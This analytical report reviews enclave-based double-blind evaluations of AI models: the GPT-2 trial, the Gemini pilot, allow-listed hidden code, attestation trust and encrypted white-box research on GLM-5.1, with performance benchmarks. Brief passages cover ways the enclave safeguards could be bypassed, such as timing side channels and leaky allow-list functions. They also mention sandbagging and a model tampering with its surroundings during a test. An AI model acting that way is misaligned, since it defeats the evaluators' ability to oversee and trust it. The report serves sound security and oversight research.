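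Neither of these policies checks what the code does, so the main protection is still a person reading it. OpenMined's *Part 4*, a chapter of the PySyft tutorial, shows this review at an imaginary cancer research centre. The data owner reads a researcher's code, runs it on the mock records and then on the real ones, and then approves the request. The researcher's program, which learns to classify tumours, gets 59% of its test cases right on the mock data and 97% on the real data. Because the mock records are invented, the 59% shows only that the program runs.

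In the tutorial, the owner also sees the real result before the researcher does and can still refuse to release it, whereas in the enclave trial the result went straight to the researcher. That suits an evaluator who wants to keep her findings from the developer, but the developer cannot check the result for leaks first, so the developer's reviewers have to work out from the code alone what the result will disclose.

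Mock assets also have a drawback for the evaluator, which was clearer in a related project. In *third party evals*, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, describes hosting a private set of over 200,000 training documents, some from a non-public dataset that the institute supplied. An outside evaluator used PySyft to search the set by keyword for three biological agents. The search for "subtilis", a soil bacterium, found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of what it returned was relevant. The search for "RSV", a respiratory virus, found 60%, but only 11% of what it returned was relevant.

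An evaluator can't discover a weakness like that from invented documents. EleutherAI could measure it only because it already knew which documents contained the agents. It concluded that evaluators should establish how well a test works before running it remotely. For a language model, the obvious way to do this is to try the test on an open model first, though a method that works there may still fail on the closed one.

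### Twenty-eight minutes

Creating and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The participants spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%, waiting for the assets to reach the enclave, the code to run and the result to come back. Human work took up the other 27 minutes. Trask and colleagues consider the computing time uninteresting, since better engineering could shorten it, and want future research to look for ways to avoid the human work.

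The 4% figure is a poor guide to how a real evaluation would divide its time, because five questions to a model as small as GPT-2 need almost no computation. If people spent the same 27 minutes approving a job that ran for ten hours, computation would take up about 96% of the total time.

The 27-minute figure is more useful, but as a lower bound. Everyone was on one call, so no request had to wait for someone to see it. The reviewers had no secrets at stake, so they had little reason to argue over a line of code or consult a lawyer. The figure also comes from a single run and excludes the time each organisation needed to agree to take part. At ONS, queues and approvals of that kind account for most of a researcher's wait.

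In an outside account of the trial, Beers and Toner say the evaluation took "under two hours" once both assets were in the enclave. This is compatible with 71 seconds, but suggests they meant a different measurement. Neither account explains the difference.

Other sources give better evidence that people are the bottleneck. Trask and colleagues (2026) later evaluated a proprietary Gemini model in an enclave and still named legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, draws on interviews and workshops with AI labs, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics between 2021 and 2023. It describes collaborations that struggled even when the enclave worked as intended, because governance took effort, people were unsure how the system enforced its policies, and they found the security guarantees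 hard to interpret. The account gives no numbers, and an interface designer is likely to notice problems of this sort, but it fits what participants in the trial said.

### What the organisers hoped to measure

Trask and colleagues propose judging the procedure by how far the participants trusted its security, how much time and staff it needed, and how much bureaucracy it involved, which they define as the time each party needed to collect its internal approvals. They published the timing of the call and some comments on usability, but no measure of trust and no figure for the approvals. A developer deciding whether to try this would probably find it more useful to know how many weeks its lawyers and security staff will need than how long the call takes.

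Participants felt that the process exposed too much technical detail. On the call, they brought up the lock icon in web browsers, which lets users see that a connection is secure without reading certificates. They wanted an equally simple way to confirm that a result had come from a sound enclave. Trask and colleagues (2026) still describe this as an eventual goal.

The lock icon is an awkward model to follow because users often take it to mean that a website is trustworthy, when it means only that the connection is encrypted. In a study by Google, only 11% of participants correctly identified its meaning. Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* quotes Chrome's security team as saying that nearly all phishing sites use encrypted connections too, and reports that Chrome would replace the icon. Similarly, an enclave's lock could confirm that the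 approved code ran on a genuine chip, but a careless reader might conclude that the code was harmless or the evaluation good.

### What remained exposed

The procedure hid the weights and the questions, but Beers and Toner point out that Anthropic could still read the institute's evaluation code. A real evaluator may consider her method as sensitive as her questions. OpenMined was already working on a way to hide code as well.

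The researcher, in turn, could see the model's full architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of its layers. GPT-2's architecture is public, but developers often keep the architectural details of their newest models secret. Trask and colleagues (2024) hoped to hide the architecture through deferred execution, in which a researcher specifies operations on a model and the system carries them out later, out of her sight. Two years later, hiding the architecture was still listed as future work.

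A larger model has to run on many GPUs that exchange data throughout the computation, which creates a risk the trial could not have revealed. Even if the GPUs encrypt everything they send, somebody watching the traffic might learn about the model from its timing, a leak that security researchers call a side channel. Trask and colleagues say that researchers must study and address such leaks before using clusters of enclaves. They also leave open how to schedule large jobs on a cluster and how the parties would negotiate the cost.

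Beers and Toner are more confident. They grant that the largest models will need significant engineering work, but consider the foundational research challenges solved. They conclude that developers can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. The trial doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Nobody had studied the side channels, and because the model was GPT-2, no security team had to decide whether to put its own company's weights in an enclave. The participants did show that a company and a government body could agree on a computation and have an enclave carry it out.

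In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026), OpenMined makes more modest claims about the trial than Beers and Toner do. It says the trial produced useful feedback on security and usability but missed the central milestone of having two organisations protect assets that were really confidential.

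## The 2026 double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model

In the summer of 2026, two outside evaluators tested a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside an enclave. Their questions were confidential, so this time both sides had secrets to protect. AVERI, the evaluation institute that worked with Apollo on its paper about deeper access, went first, using unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed with its own prompt set. OpenMined again supplied the software. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the project on Google DeepMind's website on 27 August. The technical report by Trask and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, came out the same day and appeared as a preprint in November.

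Trask and colleagues claim "cryptographic guarantees" for both sides' secrets. A TechRepublic news article, *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026), described the arrangement as a cryptographic wall. The claim holds up well for the weights, but the secrecy of the prompts depends on trusting Google, which was not supposed to see them.

### Why the prompts had to stay hidden

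Trask and colleagues cite a study as evidence that test questions end up in training data. They say it found leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an outside summary of the pilot, treats that fraction as Trask and colleagues' interpretation, because the study's abstract mentions only "substantial instances".

They also cite a developer (Meta, according to MINT Research) that tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard before a release. Hiding the questions wouldn't have prevented this, because a developer can pick the highest of 27 scores without seeing the questions. In an enclave, an evaluator could prevent it by refusing to approve repeat runs.

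AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Data providers produced them under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons didn't share them widely even with the working groups that had defined the hazards, which included AVERI. Singapore's prompts were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues give no further details of that run.

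MLCommons keeps some prompts in reserve so that it can rotate them. If an enclave works as intended, an evaluator can test several models with the same prompt without the developers seeing it.

### The machine and the procedure

The evaluation ran on one Google Cloud virtual machine with one 80 GB NVIDIA H100 GPU. Intel's TDX technology encrypted the virtual machine's main memory, and the H100 ran in its own confidential mode. The machine was part of Confidential Space, Google's service for running attested software in encrypted virtual machines. It ran Google's libraries for Gemini, NVIDIA's attestation software, and PySyft. MLCommons had already used Confidential Space to evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models.

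The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe follows the outline of the 2024 trial, with mock assets, code review and joint approval, but changes several steps. Mock assets are now optional, and the owner of a model with a standard interface can name the interface instead. The party that launches the enclave pays for it and gains only the power to switch it off. After checking the attestation, both parties upload their real assets and code before the review rather than after it, and they may redact parts of the code. Nothing runs until both have approved. When they submit the code, they choose whether one or both will receive the result.

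In the pilot, Google streamed Gemini's weights into the enclave at start-up. A Google program answered the prompts through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. AVERI encrypted the prompts beforehand. Afterwards, it decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them. AVERI received whole answers, whereas the evaluator in Trask and colleagues' diagram of the general method receives only aggregate scores. Because the grading happened outside the enclave, AVERI didn't have to show Google any grading code or find a way to hide it.

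The pilot made access more secure for the evaluators but no deeper, since they had only black-box access. MINT Research nevertheless presents the pilot as one way to provide the deep, secure access that AVERI's founding paper on auditing calls for.

### Hiding the code as well

In the puzzle of the two millionaires, both can read the program, and only their bank balances are secret. A model evaluation is harder because the programs contain secrets too. Google has to supply inference code, which turns weights and a prompt into an answer, and a competitor could learn from this code how Gemini is built. An evaluator's code may reveal her method. But if both sides hide their code, neither can tell whether its own secrets will be copied out of the enclave by the other's program.

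The solution Trask and colleagues propose relies on programs being made of functions, which are made of smaller functions. At some level, these functions are too basic to be secret. For example, a neural network written in PyTorch, a public software library, is a long series of calls to operations such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers. The developer's secret is which operations it uses and how it combines them.

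Google can therefore black out the sensitive parts of its code, provided those parts call only functions on an agreed allow-list. No function on the list may send data over the network or write it anywhere from which it would leave the enclave. When a party submits code, a tool called syft-restrict checks the blacked-out parts against the list. The other party then receives the redacted code with an attestation that the hidden parts passed.

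The reasoning is sound within limits. If hidden code can only call functions from the list, and none of them can send data out, then no combination of them can either. But one careless entry, such as a function that saves an array to a shared disk, would break the guarantee, and the same libraries contain such functions alongside the harmless ones. The list also can't prevent subtler signals. For example, hidden code could take slightly longer over some prompts than others, and whoever runs the machine might be able to measure the difference.

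The allow-list is also better suited to protecting prompts than weights. Google's hidden code reads the prompts, but the result goes to the evaluator, so blocking the network is nearly enough to keep the prompts from Google. The evaluator's hidden code is more dangerous because she receives the result. If her code could read the weights, it could copy them into the result using only harmless-looking functions for copying and joining arrays, and the enclave would deliver them to her.

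Trask and colleagues say that the evaluator's allow-list must exclude functions that leak intellectual property, as well as those that use the network. They don't explain how to identify functions that leak, and almost any function that passes its input along would seem to do so. The pilot avoided the problem because the evaluators needed only the model's answers, but a researcher who wants to work with activations will face it.

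The team could not fully apply the method even to Google's side. Gemini's code used Google's own implementations of some components, and rebuilding the model from open-source ones was too large an engineering task for the project, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Trask and colleagues do not say what Singapore's institute knew or accepted.

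AVERI's decision seems reasonable, since the worst likely outcome was the loss of some test prompts. But Isaac and colleagues say the method will matter most for highly sensitive evaluations, such as those for cybersecurity or by government bodies. An agency whose prompts contained classified information would have much more reason to insist on the part of the method that the pilot left unfinished.

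### What protected the weights

Google took little risk with its weights because they stayed in its own cloud and the evaluators could only query the model. An ordinary API protects weights from customers in the same way. The enclave benefited Google by letting it offer the evaluators secrecy without sending them the model.

Trask and colleagues' argument for enclaves assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't collude against the user. This assumption is easy to accept for the weights, because Google was the cloud company and had no reason to conspire with Intel to steal its own model. A physical attack on the chip would also have required access to a Google data centre.

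The arrangement created some new risks for Google. A developer can watch its API for strange queries that might be attempts to extract information about the model, but in this evaluation Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. OpenMined's software also ran on the same machine as the weights. Google's main safeguard was that no code could run without its approval.

In principle, an enclave can also protect weights from people inside the company. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may want to keep its weights private from some of its own staff. An administrator who can manage a virtual machine but can't read its memory is less of a threat. Trask and colleagues don't list protection from insiders among their aims, however.

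The security of the weights would depend much more on the enclave if they were on somebody else's computer. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a draft standard for that situation in September 2026. A developer sends encrypted weights along with conditions that the receiving machine must meet. The machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker and returns an attestation tied to it. The broker releases the decryption key only if the attestation matches the challenge and meets the developer's conditions.

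OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. But Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that the 91 public tests use synthetic certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. A valid signature also can't show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the chip. Google didn't have to rely on such a system, because its weights never left its own cloud.

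### What protected the prompts

The evaluators were in a weaker position because they wanted to hide their prompts from Google, which also ran the machine and supplied most of what they had to trust.

| Component | Supplier | What the evaluators could check |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Intel | The certificate for its signing key, but not its closed microcode and firmware |
| GPU | NVIDIA | An attestation, using NVIDIA's software |
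| Operating system | Google | Public source code and expected fingerprints, but no identical rebuild |
| Attestation service | Google | The service's verdict, which depends on Google |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Its public source code |
| Gemini's inference code | Google | Only part of the code |

Gemini's code had to read each prompt in plain text to answer it, and memory encryption does not protect data from a program authorized to run inside the enclave. The allow-list was meant to stop this program from sending the prompts anywhere, but it covered only part of the code.

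An operating system that blocks all unapproved traffic could still confine a misbehaving program. Google publishes the source code of Confidential Space's operating system and the fingerprints that users should expect, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build requires Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can compile the source and get the same fingerprint. An evaluator could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but she could not check for herself that this version matched the public source.

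Attestation also depended on Google. In the design by Trask and colleagues, each party checks the attestation report itself, without having to trust a central service. In the pilot, Google's services signed and verified the report, which the team acknowledges required the evaluators to trust Google more.

As a result, Google might not have needed Intel's help to get the prompts. It could have tried to hide a leak in the inference code, publish the fingerprint of an altered operating system, or vouch for a machine that wasn't what it appeared to be. There is no evidence that it did any of these things. But the argument for a cryptographic guarantee is that breaking it would require two companies to collude, and in this evaluation Google alone might have been able to break it.

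The evaluators still got considerably better protection than an API offers. A developer that promises not to log API prompts receives them in plain text, and one badly configured server can log them by accident. In the enclave, Google's engineers couldn't read the machine's memory, and the chip destroyed the encryption key at shutdown. Google also couldn't decide afterward to obtain the prompts. It would have had to plan the theft in advance, build it into its software and hope that no employee or outside reviewer noticed.

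Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." More accurately, Google was very unlikely to see them by accident. That protection is still valuable, because Trask and colleagues are worried about inadvertent leaks into training data as well as deliberate ones. But it isn't enough for an evaluator who doesn't trust the developer.

Independent checks could close much of this gap. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services that run customers' prompts in hardware enclaves. An auditor compares each attestation with fingerprints built from public source code, and public logs preserve the attestations so others can check them later. This works only for code that a company is willing to publish, which excludes some of Gemini's code.

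A developer can pay outside experts to read code that has to stay secret. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed Private AI Compute, a different Google system for sealed computing. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review between April and September 2025, and it covered the controls on outgoing calls, which matter most to an evaluator. A similar review of Gemini's inference code would have let AVERI rely on a consultancy's judgement as well as Google's. Such a review would take too long to repeat for every evaluation, but several evaluations could share one if the code stayed the same.

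Evaluators could also put invented facts in a few of their prompts and check whether later Gemini models repeat them. They would learn of a leak only after it had happened, but the risk of getting caught might discourage leaks. Miller reports that the security researcher HD Moore did something similar, planting fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watching for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' prompts on to such providers, disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. Three providers are a tiny sample, and the disconnections alone don't show what went wrong.

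### An old model and no scores

Calling the model "frontier class" is generous. MINT Research notes that Google's developer blog had called Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the fastest and cheapest model in its family. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* lists a preview version from June 2025. A successor was available by March 2026, when Google published its *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation*. By mid-August, a user of Google's developer forum was complaining about the next version in a post titled *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is NOT an adequate replacement*.

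A small, old model was a sensible choice for a first attempt. It fitted on a single GPU, unlike the largest models. Its weights were also far more valuable than the GPT-2 weights used in 2024, since Google wanted to keep them secret. But a thief would have gained much less from them than from the weights of Google's best model, so the pilot is weak evidence that Google's security staff would approve the same arrangement for its best model.

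Nobody published a score. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and the public got only the method. Trask and colleagues don't report the number of prompts or the running time either, so readers can't tell how safely the model behaved or whether secrecy affected the result.

AVERI could have tested the second point by running reserve prompts alongside AILuminate prompts that had already passed through developers' APIs. If the two sets were equally hard and Gemini had done clearly better on the exposed prompts, contamination would have been a likely explanation. AVERI could have published the difference in scores without revealing any of the prompts.

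The evaluators also had to trust Google about which model they were testing. Trask and colleagues explain how to verify the software in the enclave, but they describe no check that the weights matched the ones Google's customers use. Google supplied the weights and knew that a test was under way. An evaluator could look for a crude substitution by sending harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public API and comparing the answers.

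Everyone who reported on the pilot from the inside had a stake in it. Trask, the lead author, lists affiliations with both Google and OpenMined. Of the paper's 30 authors, 15 are affiliated with Google, four with AVERI, two with MLCommons and one with Singapore's institute. OpenMined names Google among its early funders. AVERI, however, took no payment for the work, according to its director, Miles Brundage. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their APIs, including Google DeepMind's.

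These connections are a reason to want an outside review, but they don't seem to have made the technical report evasive. It discloses the hidden code, the builds that nobody else can reproduce and Google's role in attestation, none of which the company's announcement mentions.

### After the pilot

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make it safer to test advanced models for dangerous skills such as hacking. They suggest that if a model altered its own weights or the software around it, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This doesn't follow from the mechanism they describe, because the chip takes fingerprints as software loads. They warn that an administrator who could log in could change the code after the enclave had issued its signed fingerprint. A model that tampered with its surroundings while running would pose the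 same problem, so the enclave would have to keep measuring itself throughout the test.

New laws may increase the demand for secure access. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. Carly Tryens, who wrote AVERI's account of the pilot, argues that such rules require security and privacy with little guidance on how to achieve them. According to MINT Research, she wants policymakers to be ambitious in requiring deep and secure access.

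In July 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, announced a testing programme that does not use double-blind enclaves. It accepts models from developers and confidential datasets from their owners. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST runs the tests in its own sequestered environment and keeps the data out of model training. Developers and dataset owners both have to trust NIST, but if they are willing to, this is easier to arrange than an allow-list.

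Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated that autumn over evaluators who would work inside their companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a proposal for company employees to watch the evaluators work. That would help protect the developer's secrets but leave the evaluator's less protected. The talks also covered how much control the companies would have over what evaluators publish, which an enclave doesn't settle.

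OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, which uses enclaves to hide customers' prompts from the company running the model. If developers start selling this as an ordinary service, an evaluator who needs only black-box access could protect her questions by signing up as a customer. She would still have to trust the closed code that handled her prompts. But she would be testing the model that other customers use, and the developer might not know she was running a test.

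## Running white-box research on a very large model inside an enclave

The evaluators in the Gemini pilot saw only the model's answers. A few months earlier, Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, had read the activations of a much larger model. It ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute, to read the activations.

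In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that encryption made this research 33 to 38% slower and conclude that the approach works well enough. They write for Tinfoil, which sells the platform Pour Demain used.

GLM-5.1 came out in April 2026 under a licence that lets anyone download its weights, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware. So, as in the 2024 trial, no developer had to decide whether to trust the enclave with secret weights. But GLM-5.1 has roughly 500 times as many parameters as the largest version of GPT-2, which made this a far harder test of the technology.

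### An interface in place of the weights

Pour Demain's work on the problem goes back to Tlaie and Farrell (2025), *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. Tlaie also worked with Charnock on the three access levels. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a design with three parts: a hardware enclave, an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" between the researcher and the model, and a controlled exit for results.

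The interface lets the researcher run a fixed set of operations but not read the weights directly. McCann-Sayles and Verma list four: activation capture, steering, input gradients and expert-routing analysis. Researchers use captured activations for probes and input gradients to compute attacks on a model.

Expert-routing analysis shows which parts of the model handled each token. GLM-5.1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. According to the cloud company Vultr, GLM-5.1's predecessor, GLM-5, has 744 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active at a time. A researcher could check whether the router consistently sends questions about pathogens to the same experts.

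These four operations give an evaluator less than the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe, because they don't include fine-tuning, which worked best in the UK institute's sandbagging contest.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls the enclave hardware "production-ready" but says that somebody still has to build and validate the interface. Pour Demain's test made a start by demonstrating activation capture with vllm-lens and an access-control layer. The published timings don't cover input gradients, which require running the model backwards from output to input. Serving software such as vLLM, which vllm-lens depends on, isn't built to do that.

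### Why research tools make encryption expensive

A GPU does the arithmetic in a language model, following commands from the CPU, the computer's general-purpose processor. Normally the GPU can read commands and data directly from the CPU's memory, but in confidential mode it can't, because that memory is encrypted. Instead, the CPU encrypts each item and puts it in a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches and decrypts it. Results return the same way.

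Once the data reach the GPU, computation runs at nearly full speed, because NVIDIA's chips block outside access to the GPU's own memory without encrypting it. The delay therefore depends mainly on how often the CPU and GPU communicate. NVIDIA says that submitting work securely is often the larger source of delay in inference, and that the slowdown is greatest for small pieces of work.

Generating one token can take hundreds of GPU operations. To avoid sending a separate command for each, serving software records the sequence once, in what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, and replays it with a single command. But vllm-lens uses hooks, small pieces of Python code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. Replaying a CUDA graph doesn't run the Python code, so vllm-lens turns CUDA graphs off. The CPU then has to issue every operation separately, which is called eager mode, and confidential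 mode adds a delay each time.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured this delay on a B200, a GPU from the generation after the H200. Each command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. From this they derive a simple rule for the time that encryption adds to each step of generation:

$$\Delta t\approx n\times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

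Here $n$ is the number of commands the CPU sends per step. They also built a small program that imitates a language model and sends 181 commands per step. In eager mode, encryption increased the time per step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds, or 2.4 times. With all the commands in one recording, encryption increased the time per step from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, or 4%.

The rule predicts an increase of 2.2 milliseconds in eager mode, but the program slowed by 3.7. Asad and Grunseid advise treating 12 microseconds as a minimum, partly because they measured 31 microseconds per command with eight GPUs in use. The rule explains the pattern well, but an evaluator who relied on it would underestimate the slowdown.

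### The published timings

Tinfoil's results cover GLM-5.1 and a second model that McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name. The times in seconds must be for the second model, because the percentages calculated from them differ from those reported for GLM-5.1.

| Set-up | Unnamed model, no encryption | Unnamed model, encrypted | Increase, unnamed model | Increase, GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
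| Eager mode, no research tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Eager mode with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

GLM-5.1's figure is 33.4%, so the range of "33 to 38%" that McCann-Sayles and Verma give for it seems to combine the two models' figures.

Without encryption, using vllm-lens on the unnamed model made a run take about 3.5 times as long. Encryption added another 38%, so the encrypted research run took 4.9 times as long as normal unencrypted serving. Copying the activations accounts for very little of this. With encryption, vllm-lens added less than 3% to the time the model took in eager mode alone. Without encryption, the model ran slightly slower in eager mode alone than with vllm-lens attached, which is presumably noise.

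Eager mode is therefore a bigger concern for an evaluator than encryption. At these rates, a job that takes ten hours at normal serving speed would take about 35 hours with vllm-lens, and 49 with encryption as well. Removing the encryption would save 14 of those 49 hours, while a research tool that ran at normal serving speed would save about 38, even with the encryption on.

McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest, as future work, keeping eager mode only for the layers a researcher wants to examine and replaying recordings for the rest. This would help a researcher who reads one layer, but not one who wants every layer. To help with every layer, a tool could perhaps include the copying in the recording and collect the activations from GPU memory at the end of each step.

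These results are limited because McCann-Sayles and Verma don't report how many tokens the runs produced or how many requests ran at once, both of which affect encryption overhead. They also give no times in seconds for GLM-5.1, so it is unclear how much eager mode slowed that model.

The overhead may be lower for some kinds of research. Scoring an existing prompt with a probe takes only one pass through the model. The GPU processes all the prompt's tokens together, so each command does much more work than when the model generates a reply one token at a time.

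### How the usual "under 5%" compares

GLM-5.1's 6.7% overhead in normal serving is close to the "less than 5%" that Trask and colleagues cite from NVIDIA. Phala, another company that sells confidential computing, found an overhead below 5% for most typical queries on an H100 in its benchmark *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024). A preprint of the study, *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), gives the limit as 7%.

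Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), engineers at Anonym, a Mozilla company, found a larger slowdown in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They rented the same kind of machine that the Gemini pilot used and tested two open models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. Encryption increased the wait for the first token by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger.

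They report drops in total output of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided the difference by the encrypted speed. Relative to the normal speed, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%, still several times the usual figure. They recommend reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity as a starting point.

Much of the disagreement between benchmarks seems to come from software. After generating a token, the GPU sends it back to the CPU, which normally prepares the next step during the transfer. In confidential mode, unmodified serving software waits for the transfer to finish. Asad and Grunseid found that this reduced one GPU's output by 34 to 39%. After they moved the waiting to a separate thread, the loss fell below 1%. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the fix, because the second test used a much larger model, and larger models generally lose less. On eight GPUs, a well-tuned mixture-of-experts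 model lost about 3%.

The slowdown is much larger for software without these changes. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters, on eight B300 GPUs using standard vLLM. Confidential computing increased the time between tokens by 118% when the model handled one short request at a time and by 49% with 32 long ones. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Le and colleagues (2026) also found that the slowdown on an H200 shrank as batches and inputs grew. Evaluators can often reduce the slowdown by running many prompts together.

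Newer chips may make the problem worse. In 2026 tests, Phala found that the same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. The faster chip shortens the arithmetic but not the encrypted communication, which then takes a larger share of the time. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode slowed each command by a factor of about 2 on Hopper (the H200's generation) and 3.5 on Blackwell (the B300's). A repeat of Pour Demain's test on B300s might therefore show a loss of more than 33%, unless somebody improves the research tool first.

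Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil. Both companies benefit if customers think encryption adds little overhead, which makes Tinfoil's high figures more believable. Those figures also conflict with Tinfoil's own earlier estimate. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the overhead for normal production serving at 5 to 7%, but two weeks later Verma and Drean suggested planning for about 14% on a busy Hopper system.

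### What a larger model would require

GLM-5.1 fit on one server, but a developer's largest model might need several, and it might normally run on chips that lack NVIDIA's confidential mode. Engineers have measured some of these obstacles and worked around others.

| Obstacle | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion parameters on one server | Measured | Serving only, with no research tool |
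| Encrypted links between GPUs in one server | Measured | Available on Blackwell but not Hopper |
| Encrypted computation across several servers | Untested | Fast network transfers don't work in confidential mode |
| Models that run on TPUs or Trainium | Engineered around | Move the model to NVIDIA chips, or attach the accelerator to a CPU enclave |
| No debugger or GPU profiler | Engineered around | Timing from the CPU side, and development outside the enclave |
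| Fine-tuning | Measured | Published figures for models up to 70 billion parameters |
| Input gradients and very large activation datasets | Untested | No published timings on a large model |

Whether a model fits on a server depends mainly on the size of its weights, which take up $N\times b$ bytes of memory, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $b$ is the number of bytes used to store each one. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.1 needs 744 GB, less than the 1,128 GB available on eight H200s with 141 GB each. At two bytes per parameter it would need 1,488 GB, so Pour Demain almost certainly used weights rounded to one byte or less.

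The server also needs memory for the text it is processing. When Vultr ran GLM-5 on eight B200s at one byte per parameter, the weights took about 96 GB on each GPU. Another 69 GB per GPU was available for the text, enough for 691,392 tokens.

A model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 GB at one byte each. That would fit on eight H200s with little room to spare, and easily on eight B200s, which have 1,464 GB of usable memory. Two trillion parameters would just fit on a server with eight B300s, which have about 2,300 GB in total, and five trillion would take three of those servers. Rounding each parameter to half a byte would halve the memory needed, but an evaluator should use the same rounding as the version the developer's customers use, since rounding can change a model's behaviour slightly.

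Trask and colleagues say the next milestone is encrypted clusters, which evaluations will need because the leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. The Kimi K2.6 run suggests that one server is enough for a trillion-parameter model. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so it is hard to say how many of those models would need a cluster.

### Links between GPUs and between servers

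GPUs that share a model have to exchange partial results many times for each token. According to Verma and Drean, confidential mode on Hopper chips isolates the GPUs as a group but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. The GLM-5.1 test used H200s, which are Hopper chips, so somebody who could tap the connections inside the server might have been able to read activations. Blackwell chips encrypt these connections.

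Encrypting the links reduces bandwidth only modestly. Verma and Drean found that Blackwell kept about 89% of its normal speed on large transfers, close to what Asad and Grunseid measured. Each exchange also took 10 to 15 microseconds longer. Hopper had a similar delay without encrypting the links, so Verma and Drean attribute the delay to NVIDIA's closed firmware. Confidential mode on Blackwell also disables multicast, a feature that lets the switch between the GPUs add up their partial results.

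Using fewer GPUs reduces the number of exchanges. With Kimi K2.6 and one request at a time, Verma and Drean kept 59% of the normal speed when they split the model across four GPUs, and 46% across eight. An evaluator can use fewer GPUs only if the model fits on them.

Communication between servers is a bigger gap. A network card can normally read directly from a GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. They did not measure how much this slows communication. The encrypted path between a CPU and a GPU carries about 10 GB per second, while network cards in AI servers often carry 50.

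This rules out some of the ways companies serve large models. DaoCloud's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes running GLM-5.2, a later model in the same family, on 24 B300s in three servers. Some GPUs read prompts and pass their working memory to others that write the replies. Those transfers normally depend on the direct network access that confidential mode blocks. But DaoCloud split the work this way to meet speed targets, and an evaluator can usually accept slower replies.

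An evaluator who needs several servers to hold the model could give each server a block of consecutive layers. Only the hidden state at the end of each block would have to cross the network. For a model with 8,192 numbers per hidden state and two bytes per number, that is about 16 KB per token. A 1,000-token prompt would produce 16 MB, which takes less than two milliseconds to send at 10 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid say that splitting a model this way adds essentially no overhead under encryption, but they worked on a single server. With several servers, each enclave would also have to check the others' attestations before exchanging data.

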